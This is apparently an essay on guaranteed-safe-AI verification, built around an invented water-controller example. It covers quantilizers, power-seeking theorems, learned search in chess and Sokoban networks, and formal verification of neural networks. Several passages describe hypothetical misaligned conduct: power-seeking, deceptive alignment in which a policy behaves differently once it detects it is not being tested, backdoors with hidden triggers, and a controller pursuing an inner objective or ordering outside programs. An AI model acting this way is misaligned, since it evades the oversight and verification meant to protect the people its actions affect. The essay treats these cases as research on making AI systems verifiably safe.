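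A modest bar also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. A bar on whole policies is less restrictive because it does not limit how much planning a passing policy does. The town gives up at most the difference between the best verified score and τ.

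### When good-enough options outnumber the quiet ones

A selection procedure that picks uniformly at random among the options that passed could still tend towards one kind of outcome, because more of those options lead to it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a theorem about this tendency in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and applied it to satisficers.

In their example from Pac-Man, the player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. These three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3.

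| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer's choice | Satisficer's chance of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | 100% |

The maximizer survives under four of the six orderings. The satisficer favours survival under two, is indifferent under four and never favours death. According to the caption of Turner and Tadepalli's table, two thirds of the orderings favour survival for every decision rule shown, but for the satisficer the entries give only one third. The theorem still holds because it ignores orderings under which the rule is indifferent. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 would pass, so the satisficer would behave exactly like the maximizer.

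The proof is a counting argument. For any ordering under which the agent favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives two orderings that favour fruit. Different starting orderings give different results, so at least twice as many orderings favour fruit as favour the ghost. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of any utility function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent *retargetable* when such swaps redirect its choice. The result covers maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, agents that pick the best of a few random options, and quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform. Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency to favour the larger set power-seeking because a living player has more outcomes open to it than a dead one.

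The satisficer result assumes that the swaps leave the set of available options unchanged, but a verifier changes that set. If it removed the apple, one fruit and one ghost would remain. With a threshold of 3, two orderings would favour the fruit, two would favour the ghost, and two would produce ties. Removing options can even reverse the tendency. Suppose 100 outcomes give the controller little influence and 1,000 give it a great deal, so the high-influence outcomes have a tenfold advantage. If the verifier removes 990 of them, 10 remain, and the low-influence outcomes have the tenfold advantage. But the verifier will remove outcomes only if they break the specification. If the specification doesn't address influence, most of the 1,000 may remain.

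The theorem counts rearrangements of a utility function, but a developer chooses J deliberately, and most rearrangements of "save electricity without letting the tank run low" are goals that nobody would give a water controller. The theorem also assumes a uniform choice, whereas a real proposer may heavily favour quiet policies or hardly ever offer them. The proposer's capability matters too. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could redirect it to another room. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect. A proposer that offers only small adjustments to the present pumping schedule is similarly limited, but a more capable one might not be.

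When Turner announced *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* in a post, he called conventional worries about utility maximization "subtly misguided", though he thought the results were informative about agents that choose by the consequences they care about. A commenter showed that the theorem's "most orderings favour" relation can be circular, with most orderings favouring the first option over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, so it can't always rank three or more kinds of policy. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad includes the paper among the formal results that he thinks fail to establish that a wide variety of agents will pursue power. For the waterworks, the theorem is a reason not to count on "good enough" to favour quiet policies, but it doesn't give the probability that the engineers will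 deploy an ambitious one.

### Which pressure a satisfiable specification relieves

Dalrymple and colleagues want satisfiable specifications to relieve "optimisation pressure", and they exclude unbounded evaluations of the state of the world for the same reason. That pressure could be on the selection of a policy, on the policy's own computation, or on both.

Choosing any good-enough policy from the verified set relieves some of the pressure on selection. Once a policy's chance of a breach is below ε, the engineers gain nothing by looking for an even safer one. A bounded score without a threshold would not have this effect. The probability that the tank stays above one metre can't exceed 1, but a developer who wants to maximize it can keep raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 and so on. J needs a threshold too, because if the engineers deploy the verified policy with the highest savings, the pressure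 moves from safety to saving electricity.

Satisfying a specification completely may also be very hard. If only one candidate in a billion does so, the proposer has to optimize heavily to find it, and can stop only once it has. A trained proposer may learn to exploit any gap between the specification and what its writers intended. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this danger when they discuss Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for an AI system with strong optimization or planning capabilities.

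The requirement does little to limit optimization inside the policy. Even if all five thousand pumping plans that policy D simulates fully satisfy the specification, D still ranks them by cost. To reduce that optimization, an engineer would have to rewrite D to stop at the first plan that satisfies the specification and costs less than a fixed amount. The definition of guaranteed safe AI permits this design but doesn't require it.

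### Soares's toy case

In a comment asking Dalrymple for a toy example, Nate Soares of MIRI tried to restate the 2022 plan. The plan relied on a set of world models broad enough that at least one would expose any harmful scheme, yet narrow enough that some useful policy would still pass. Soares thought the plan depended heavily on this balance. He expected a minimal case to show a milder optimization that was neither satisficing nor repeated improvement on a current plan. He also noted that whatever finds a policy that passes puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

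Dalrymple does not appear to have published this demonstration. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives eight example applications, from code translation to stabilizing the climate. It lists the components of each system but does not derive which policies would pass.

Quantilizers come close to what Soares wanted. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, each of which may do some hidden harm. The harm is never negative and averages at most 1 across all the actions. The verifier passes a policy only if its expected harm is at most 10 under every assignment of harms that fits this description. A maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring action fails, because that action might carry the entire harm of 1,000. To pass, a policy must give no action a probability above 1%, so it has to spread its choices over at least 100 actions. The best-scoring policy that passes picks at random from the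 top 100, which makes it a quantilizer. MIRI reports Taylor's general result that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

The bar always admits the best verified policy, which does no harm in this toy case because that policy is itself mild. The worst-case proof produces the mildness, and a performance bar would add nothing to it. But the case involves a single decision and needs a trustworthy figure for the average hidden cost. Soares would probably not have counted it as new, since quantilizers were seven years old by then and MIRI had presented them as a way of formalizing satisficing. The agent must also still find the 100 highest-scoring actions, and it may search all 1,000 to do so.

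## Whether a performance bar leads to policies that search

In the waterworks example, which uses invented pass rates, two thirds of the candidates that cleared the high bar were policies that search, because few other policies could clear it. A real bar has this effect only if scoring well without searching is hard.

No bar strictly requires search, because a table can reproduce any policy's behaviour, but the table may be too large to store. Suppose the water controller needs only the time of day and the current readings, with 96 quarter-hours, 100 tank levels, 100 pressures and 50 chlorine concentrations. The table then has 48 million rows and would fit on a phone. If the right action depends on every reading from the past day, the number of rows has more than 500 digits. In practice, a bar requires search if no other policy can clear it with the memory, training and computing time available.

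### The 2019 argument for learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of when training might produce a policy that searches. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer, and they call a model it produces a *mesa-optimizer* if that model is also an optimizer. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they offered theoretical considerations instead of examples.

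Their argument is directly relevant to a performance bar because it starts from a minimum level of performance. To guarantee a minimum score, something must rule out the policies that fall below it. They measure this selection in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so ten bits pick out one option in 1,024. Training can do the selection in advance by tuning the policy's responses, or the policy can do it at run time by searching for a good action.

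Tuning has to cover every situation the policy may meet, while search only has to deal with the one that has arisen. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training has P bits to spend, and a policy that can contribute x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations, so the total for each is

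(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that maximizes this total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and search becomes more attractive. In the invented example below, P is 100 bits, and a search routine that contributes 10 bits uses 60 of them.

| Situations, N | Bits per situation, tuning only | Bits per situation, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
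| 6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.4 |

Training that maximizes the total will produce a searcher whenever there are more than six situations. A performance bar is less demanding. With 20 situations, either policy passes a bar of 4 bits, but only the searcher passes a bar of 10 bits. With 100 situations, only the searcher passes the bar of 4 bits. So a bar can require search because it is high or because the task covers many situations.

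Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that no two situations have anything in common. A pumping rule that works in a mild heatwave will probably work in a slightly hotter one, so there may be far fewer truly different situations than possible readings.

Training may also produce a searcher because search is compact. Training methods tend to favour simple policies, and a list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. Even training on a single maze might produce a general maze solver if the pressure for short programs is strong enough. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because it favours answers worked out during training.

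Even a useful search routine may be hard for training to find. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, and half a search routine may be no better than none. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can nevertheless teach depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backs up to try another, to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A network with k layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 3 steps for four layers and 129 for ten. However, the training data consist of carefully chosen examples with the reasoning written out, which give the network much more help than rewards for good results alone.

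### What competence at many goals implies

A policy that plans must be able to predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy which does well enough at many goals contains a predictive model of its environment. This model is part of the policy and is separate from the verifier's world model.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them must not change over time. The policy sees the full state, receives a goal as an input and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice among several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The performance bar is that, for every goal of depth up to n, the policy's chance of success must be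 at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the policy's choices alone, we can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof offers the policy a series of bets. Suppose a sticky valve opens on 80% of attempts. With its first action, the policy must choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts: that the valve opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. When r is small the second goal is easier, and when r is large the first is. A perfect policy switches from one to the other when r reaches about 80, which reveals the 80%. An imperfect policy may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less precise. For this valve, the largest possible errors are:

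| Goal depth, n | Failure rate δ = 10% | Failure rate δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Lowering the performance bar doesn't remove the need for a world model when a task is broad and has long sequences of subgoals. If the sequences are long enough, even a policy that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must contain a fairly accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If an event such as a burst main has a probability of 0.1%, then with n = 101 and δ = 10% the model's error can be almost five times that probability, so a policy could meet the bar with a model that leaves the event out entirely.

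Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to partially observable environments and to stochastic policies, for which δ must be below one half. He also showed that a policy needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

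The result is very different for short-term goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for every goal that must be reached immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on the transition probabilities. Such a policy has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to record how likely that is.

A policy can also contain a world model without using it to search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a policy encodes a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. The theorem could not show this, because the estimate depends only on the policy's choices, and searching is a matter of how those choices are produced. An enormous table that makes the same choices contains the same world model, in the theorem's sense, but never searches. The goals used in the proof also require little planning. In Cifuentes's account, after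 the first action the best policy keeps returning to the same state and repeating the same action.

The theorem does not apply to the town's pumping controller, because that controller has one fixed goal. It could apply to a general-purpose controller that operators give a new goal every morning.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine its internal activity. Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would probably have to learn something like a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested part of this guess on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. They studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass and still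 reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The test used about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, its activity should represent the third move before it has chosen the first.

For each puzzle, they also ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activity for one square from that run into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square where the third move lands had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares would lower it only to about 37%. In a separate test, they set to zero the strength of one connection that carries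 information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this alone would lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 18% or less. The network's representation of the third move therefore helps cause its choice of the first.

This is evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which internal search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that the network processes several sequences of moves and can represent positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the original tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to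 its subtitle, learned priors override the look-ahead. So even a network that looks ahead may choose its move on other grounds.

The setting also made a positive result more likely. The puzzles were unusually hard to solve by rules of thumb, and this version of Leela had learned by imitating the output of an earlier version's tree search. A network that learned only from winning and losing might look ahead less.

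### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

Sokoban is a cleaner test because the network gets no model of the game and no search results to imitate. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a recurrent network called DRC, which learns the game by trial and error and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

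Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's future moves from its activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They then edited the plan in levels they had built, 200 with a short and a long route for the player and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route, so they added the probe's pattern for "never" along that route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one.

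| | Long route taken, probe patterns | Long route taken, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player levels | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box levels | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Changing the plan changed the route, as we should expect if the plan guides the moves. When the researchers kept the network from moving for the first five steps of a level, the plan became a better predictor of its later moves.

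These were simple levels made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried similar edits on hard levels from a standard collection. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the next move as intended in 49% of cases. The figure was 83% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any direction that did not lead to an obvious dead end. They also found that the network sometimes walked in circles before pushing anything, and that its plan improved faster while it did so. Giving it six extra steps of computation at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

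Yet they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had found a plan in the network, but no sign that it held several plans at once or measured how good each one was.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the same network. The researchers identified 59 internal maps of the board that record future moves. Erasing what these maps had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps. The network builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative signals that travel back along a route and remove it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but soon only one remained. When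 the researchers cut the connections between the two routes, both stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues presented the network as a working example of a mesa-optimizer. It generates alternatives and predicts some of the results, but it ranks them crudely, choosing the route that first connects a box to a target. Shorter routes usually connect sooner. Training pushed the network to maximize its reward, but the search it learned is more like a satisficer that takes the first route that works. The internal signals also don't reflect the small penalty that the training reward imposes for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference benign, though they used it to make the network take the longer of two routes.

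### Rhymes in language models

Chess and Sokoban networks each learn a single game, whereas language models learn from text on almost every subject. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. When they suppressed the internal features for the planned word, the line ended with a different one. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts researchers have tested.

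*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication on open models, and also reports that methods that change the facts a model recalls by shifting its overall internal activity fail to change its plans. Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, a family of open models, and argued in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that this ability appears as models grow. But a model can settle on a word in advance without comparing it with others. The replication's subtitle describes the behaviour as "early irrevocable commitment", which is a plan but may not involve any search.

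### Task breadth and the height of the bar

None of these experiments varied a performance bar, though the Sokoban work comes closest. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps of early training and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time its plans became readable. This suggests that, in Sokoban, high scores and planning develop together. However, the network in the 2025 experiment still solved some levels after losing its stored plans, so it would pass a low enough bar without them.

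A higher score doesn't always mean more search, either. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels the network solved when it had time to think before moving. This benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew somewhat on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculated that the network had developed better rules of thumb about when to think.

On some narrow tasks, a policy can meet even the highest possible bar without search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules. They add that a tabular model, which learns the answer to each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Pumping water may be closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess. People use water in a fairly regular daily pattern, so a rule such as "fill the tank at night, when electricity is cheap" might achieve most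 of the possible savings. The last few per cent might depend on combining tomorrow's weather forecast with changing electricity prices, which would favour a policy that plans.

The engineers can partly check this. If a simple rule reaches τ in their simulator and passes the verifier, their bar doesn't require search. The proposer may still offer a searcher, which will also meet the bar. If no simple rule they try reaches τ, they have some evidence that the bar selects for search, but they may just not have thought of the right rule.

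The evidence is thinner for broader tasks. The 2019 toy model suggests that even a modest bar can require search when situations are many and varied. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that a policy that meets such a bar must contain a world model, but not that it must use that model to search. The clearest experimental evidence comes from chess and Sokoban, which researchers chose because they reward planning. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

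Negative results are also hard to interpret. Taufeeque and his colleagues had full access to a network of only 1.3 million parameters, but in 2024 they missed the competing routes they found a year later. Policy C may therefore be searching even if the engineers look for search inside it and find none.

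## What a proof about behaviour says about mechanism

Engineers can overlook search in a network even when they have full access to it. They can't make the verifier check for it by adding "the controller must not search" to the specification, because a specification is a condition on events, and a search inside the controller need not change any of them.

### Same behaviour, same verdict

Let hₜ be the history at step t, which is everything the policy has observed and done so far, and let π(aₜ | hₜ) be the probability that it then takes action aₜ. The world model m supplies the probability of each new state of the world, sₜ, and each new observation, oₜ, given what has happened before. The probability of a whole course of events is the product of these terms over all steps:

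Pr[course of events] = ∏ₜ m(sₜ, oₜ | earlier events) × π(aₜ | hₜ)

Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, give every action the same probability after every history. Then every factor in the product is the same for both, so each course of events has the same probability under either policy. The chance of a breach is the sum of the probabilities of the unacceptable courses (or an integral, for continuous quantities such as pressure), so it is also the same. This holds in every model in M, so the worst case is the same too, and V(ε) contains either both policies or neither. The expected score J is an average over the same courses of events with the same probabilities, so the two policies either both meet the performance bar or both miss it.

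Policy C can be extended with a routine that simulates five thousand pumping plans, ranks them by cost and discards the ranking. The new policy contains internal search but sets the pumps exactly as C does, so a behavioural specification that rejected every policy with internal search would also have to reject C. The same routine can be added to any policy, so the specification would have to reject them all.

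More elaborate specifications don't distinguish the two policies either, as long as the model represents a policy only by its action probabilities. This includes the conditions Dalrymple and colleagues allow that compare several courses of events, or that concern what would have happened if something had been different. The exception is a condition on the system's internal state. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring an AI system never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that verifying this would require a reliable way of extracting beliefs from the system, which is difficult when nobody understands how it works.

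The argument concerns the true chance of a breach. A verifier may run out of time on the version with the extra routine, but a timeout doesn't show that the routine performs search. The two policies also get the same verdict as long as they agree on every history that some model in M allows, though they may act differently in situations outside those models.

### A solver and a stored rule

A small control problem shows how an optimizer and a simple formula can produce the same behaviour. Let x be the height of the water in a tank above its target, in centimetres. At each step the controller changes the level by u, which must be between −1 and 1, so the next level is x' = x + u. The controller minimizes

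(x + u)² + u²

The first term penalizes a level that is off target, and the second penalizes large changes. If the level is 1 cm too high, some of the options are:

| Change, u | Next level | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The best choice is −0.5. In general, the derivative of the cost with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2u, which is zero when u = −x/2. The cost curve is a parabola, so when −x/2 is outside the permitted range, the best permitted choice is the nearer limit, which is −1 when x is above 2 and 1 when x is below −2.

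One controller could contain an optimizer that solves the problem afresh at every step. It would generate values of u, predict the next level for each, compare the costs and narrow the range until it found the minimum. Another could have no optimizer and just store the formula and its two cut-offs. If the level starts 5 cm above the target, both controllers bring it down through 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 cm.

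We can also prove by hand that the level never moves further from its target. If x is above 2, the next level is x − 1, and if x is between 0 and 2, it is x/2. The same holds for negative levels with the signs reversed. The proof uses only the relation between x and u, so it applies to both controllers.

A real solver would stop near the minimum, say within a millionth, but this barely affects the level. If the level starts within 2 cm of the target, each step halves any difference between the two controllers' levels and adds at most a millionth of a centimetre, so the levels never differ by more than two millionths of a centimetre.

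Control engineers make this exchange deliberately. In model predictive control, the controller plans over a window of future steps, carries out the first step and then plans again, much as policy D does. *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) showed that for linear systems with quadratic costs and linear limits, engineers can solve the problem for all states in advance. The solution divides the states into regions, each with its own linear formula. Our tank has three regions. The optimization still takes place, but on the engineers' computer before deployment, and the deployed controller only looks up the right formula. The number of regions can grow very quickly with a longer window or more limits, so this method, called explicit model predictive control, mostly suits small problems.

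### The case for ignoring the mechanism

A supporter of guaranteed safe AI can accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter. A controller affects the town only through its actions. If the proof covers every history the controller can meet, and the world model is right, then the search cannot produce a forbidden result. This is true however many plans it examines and whatever objective it uses to rank them. (When ε is above zero, the forbidden result can still occur, but with a probability of at most ε.)

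The proof may not need to analyse the search. Suppose an unknown optimizer proposes a value of u for the tank, and a simple filter replaces it with 0 whenever it would take the level more than 5 cm from the target. If the level starts within 5 cm, it stays there forever, because a change of 0 is always available and keeps the level the same. The same proof works even if the optimizer is a superhuman planner trying to cause a flood. But the optimizer can still choose among the permitted levels, so it could hold the tank 5 cm above the target all year if that served its own objective.

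Dalrymple used this kind of reasoning in the discussion of his 2022 draft, when replying to a question about *inner misalignment*, the possibility that training produces a policy with a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. He described inner misalignment as a story about why a capable system might behave badly in unfamiliar circumstances, and said that the actual problem is the bad behaviour. He argued that model-checking could rule out that behaviour entirely, relative to the formal specification, whatever its explanation. He meant this to include deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training and testing in order to pursue a different objective later. He contrasted the approach with ordinary debugging, in which programmers fix each fault as it turns up.

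*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same claim more generally. If the verifier and the world model together establish that a system satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". Dalrymple and colleagues still think understanding a system can make a proof easier to find, since verification tools work better on modular and interpretable descriptions of its parts.

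Soares's summary of the 2022 plan describes the most ambitious version, a proof that all the policy does is put strawberries on a plate and shut down. If that proof held in the real world, knowing the AI's objective would add very little, because the specification is so complete. The town's specification is far less complete, so a controller proven to meet it could still have an inner objective that leads it to drain the river.

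Dalrymple's reply is therefore logically right, but it depends heavily on the words "relative to the formal specification". A proof can rule out the results of a misaligned objective that the specification forbids without showing that the controller has no such objective.

### Optimizers in the world and in the computation

The verifier can do more about an optimizer that the controller builds than about one it contains. If the water controller orders a program that trades electricity, placing the order is an action, and the program's trades are events. If the world model represents both, the specification can forbid trades by any program the controller has ordered, and the verifier will reject a policy that is too likely to cause one. Two policies with the same behaviour place the same orders, so building an optimizer is a behavioural property, unlike containing one.

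This works only if the model includes such programs. Dalrymple and colleagues, in defining a guaranteed safe system, call for a model of all future effects relevant to the specification, preferably one that errs towards including too many. Modellers who can't predict what an ordered program would do could therefore assume in the model that it might do anything its network connection permits. The verifier would then reject almost any policy likely to order one, and a policy that never placed an order would have the best chance of passing.

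The controller's own search is not among these events, but the modellers could add it by including the controller's processor and memory in the world model. Two policies with the same action probabilities could then cause different events, such as different memory contents or running times, so the argument that they must receive the same verdict would no longer apply. A limit on running time would be fairly easy to write down. Forbidding search itself would be much harder than listing forbidden trades, because someone would have to define search in terms of memory contents.

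### Every input or a sample

The defence depends on a proof that covers all inputs, and tests on a sample can't replace it. The water controller's lookup table, for example, has 48 million rows. If one row gives a dangerous chlorine dose, engineers who test a million different rows chosen at random have about a 2% chance of finding it. An attempt to prove that every row is safe would either reveal the dangerous row or fail to produce a proof.

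Bad rows need not be accidental, since a policy may respond to signs that it is under test and behave differently after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers have to assume their inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use, which makes such deception difficult to rule out. If the proof covers the histories that occur after deployment as well as those that occur in tests, the proven property holds even if the policy can tell them apart.

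Dalrymple and colleagues also mention backdoors, hidden faults that respond to a secret trigger and can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing it. A tester who misses a backdoor may deploy the policy because the tests found no fault. A verifier might also miss the backdoor, but a sound verifier would then fail to certify the policy, and the developer would not deploy it.

Even for ordinary faults, test records support weaker claims than they seem to. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, which suggests its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the car would still have a 37% chance of producing this record. The inference also assumes conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving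 cars once they are used to them.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Controllers are increasingly neural networks, and verifying one is much harder than checking a formula with two cut-offs. Many networks are built largely from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The stored rule for the tank happens to be a network with two of them:

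u = 1 − ½ ReLU(x + 2) + ½ ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose a verifier has to prove that u stays between −1 and 1 for every x from −5 to 5. It can begin by bounding each unit separately. The first is between 0 and 7 and the second is between 0 and 3, so u is between −2.5 and 2.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range of x at −2 and 2, where the units switch on. The network's output is linear within each part, with u equal to 1 in the first, −x/2 in the second and −1 in the third. All three stay within the limits, so the property holds for every x in the range, including values that nobody has tested.

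Verification researchers call this method branch and bound. The number of parts can double with each additional unit, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ parts, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds let the verifier discard most of them. The verifier reads every weight in the network, but it proves only a relation between inputs and outputs, which doesn't establish whether the network searches.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced what became a standard verification test, using 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs that describe the aircraft. A property might require that the network never advises a pilot to carry on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The test has 186 problems, made from ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks. Verification originally took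 from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The competition ranked 13 tools, compared with seven a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound. Its results on some of the 2026 problems were:

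| Problem | Parameters per network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Limits on power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier, slightly altered pictures | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers, slightly altered pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

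The control systems are the most similar to the waterworks. Each problem combines a controller with equations for the system it controls, and the task is to determine whether the system stays safe from every starting state within set bounds. The tool checks that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. If none can, the system stays safe for any number of steps. The proof that the tank level never moves away from its target works in the same way. The tool proved safety in six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples in the other six.

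The verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, or failed to supply a valid counterexample, in the main part of the competition. The winner did so once, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal requiring tools to produce a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds. Dalrymple and colleagues require an auditable certificate of this kind, so a competition result doesn't yet meet their standard.

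AI systems may speed up this work. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, was largely built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In the main part of the competition, it solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems with no recorded wrong answers, while the winner solved 3,164.

### The distance to large models

The image classifier with 138 million parameters makes verification look more advanced than it is, because each of its 18 properties covers only one picture and small changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel. Such a proof leaves out almost every picture the network could receive. The collision-avoidance and control problems cover wide ranges of input values, but their networks have at most six inputs.

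Transformers are harder to verify because their parts interact in more complicated ways, and the designers of the vision transformer problems had to cut the networks down to two or three layers. The winning tool verified 123 of the 200 properties. This understates how often verification succeeds on ordinary pictures, because the designers had removed the cases that a simple method could already prove. Another tool, which gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, marked all 200 properties as true. The set contains few if any false properties, so it would not reveal a tool that marks false ones as true.

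One set of competition problems does involve language. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them. But the proofs cover only the small network, not the language model. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the largest of the small vision transformers.

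Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they accept an enormous number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that checks only a model's outputs may have to try every input, since the model could fail on any input left out. A verifier that uses the weights can sometimes avoid this, as branch and bound does for small networks. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs structured enough for the verifier to check many of them at once.

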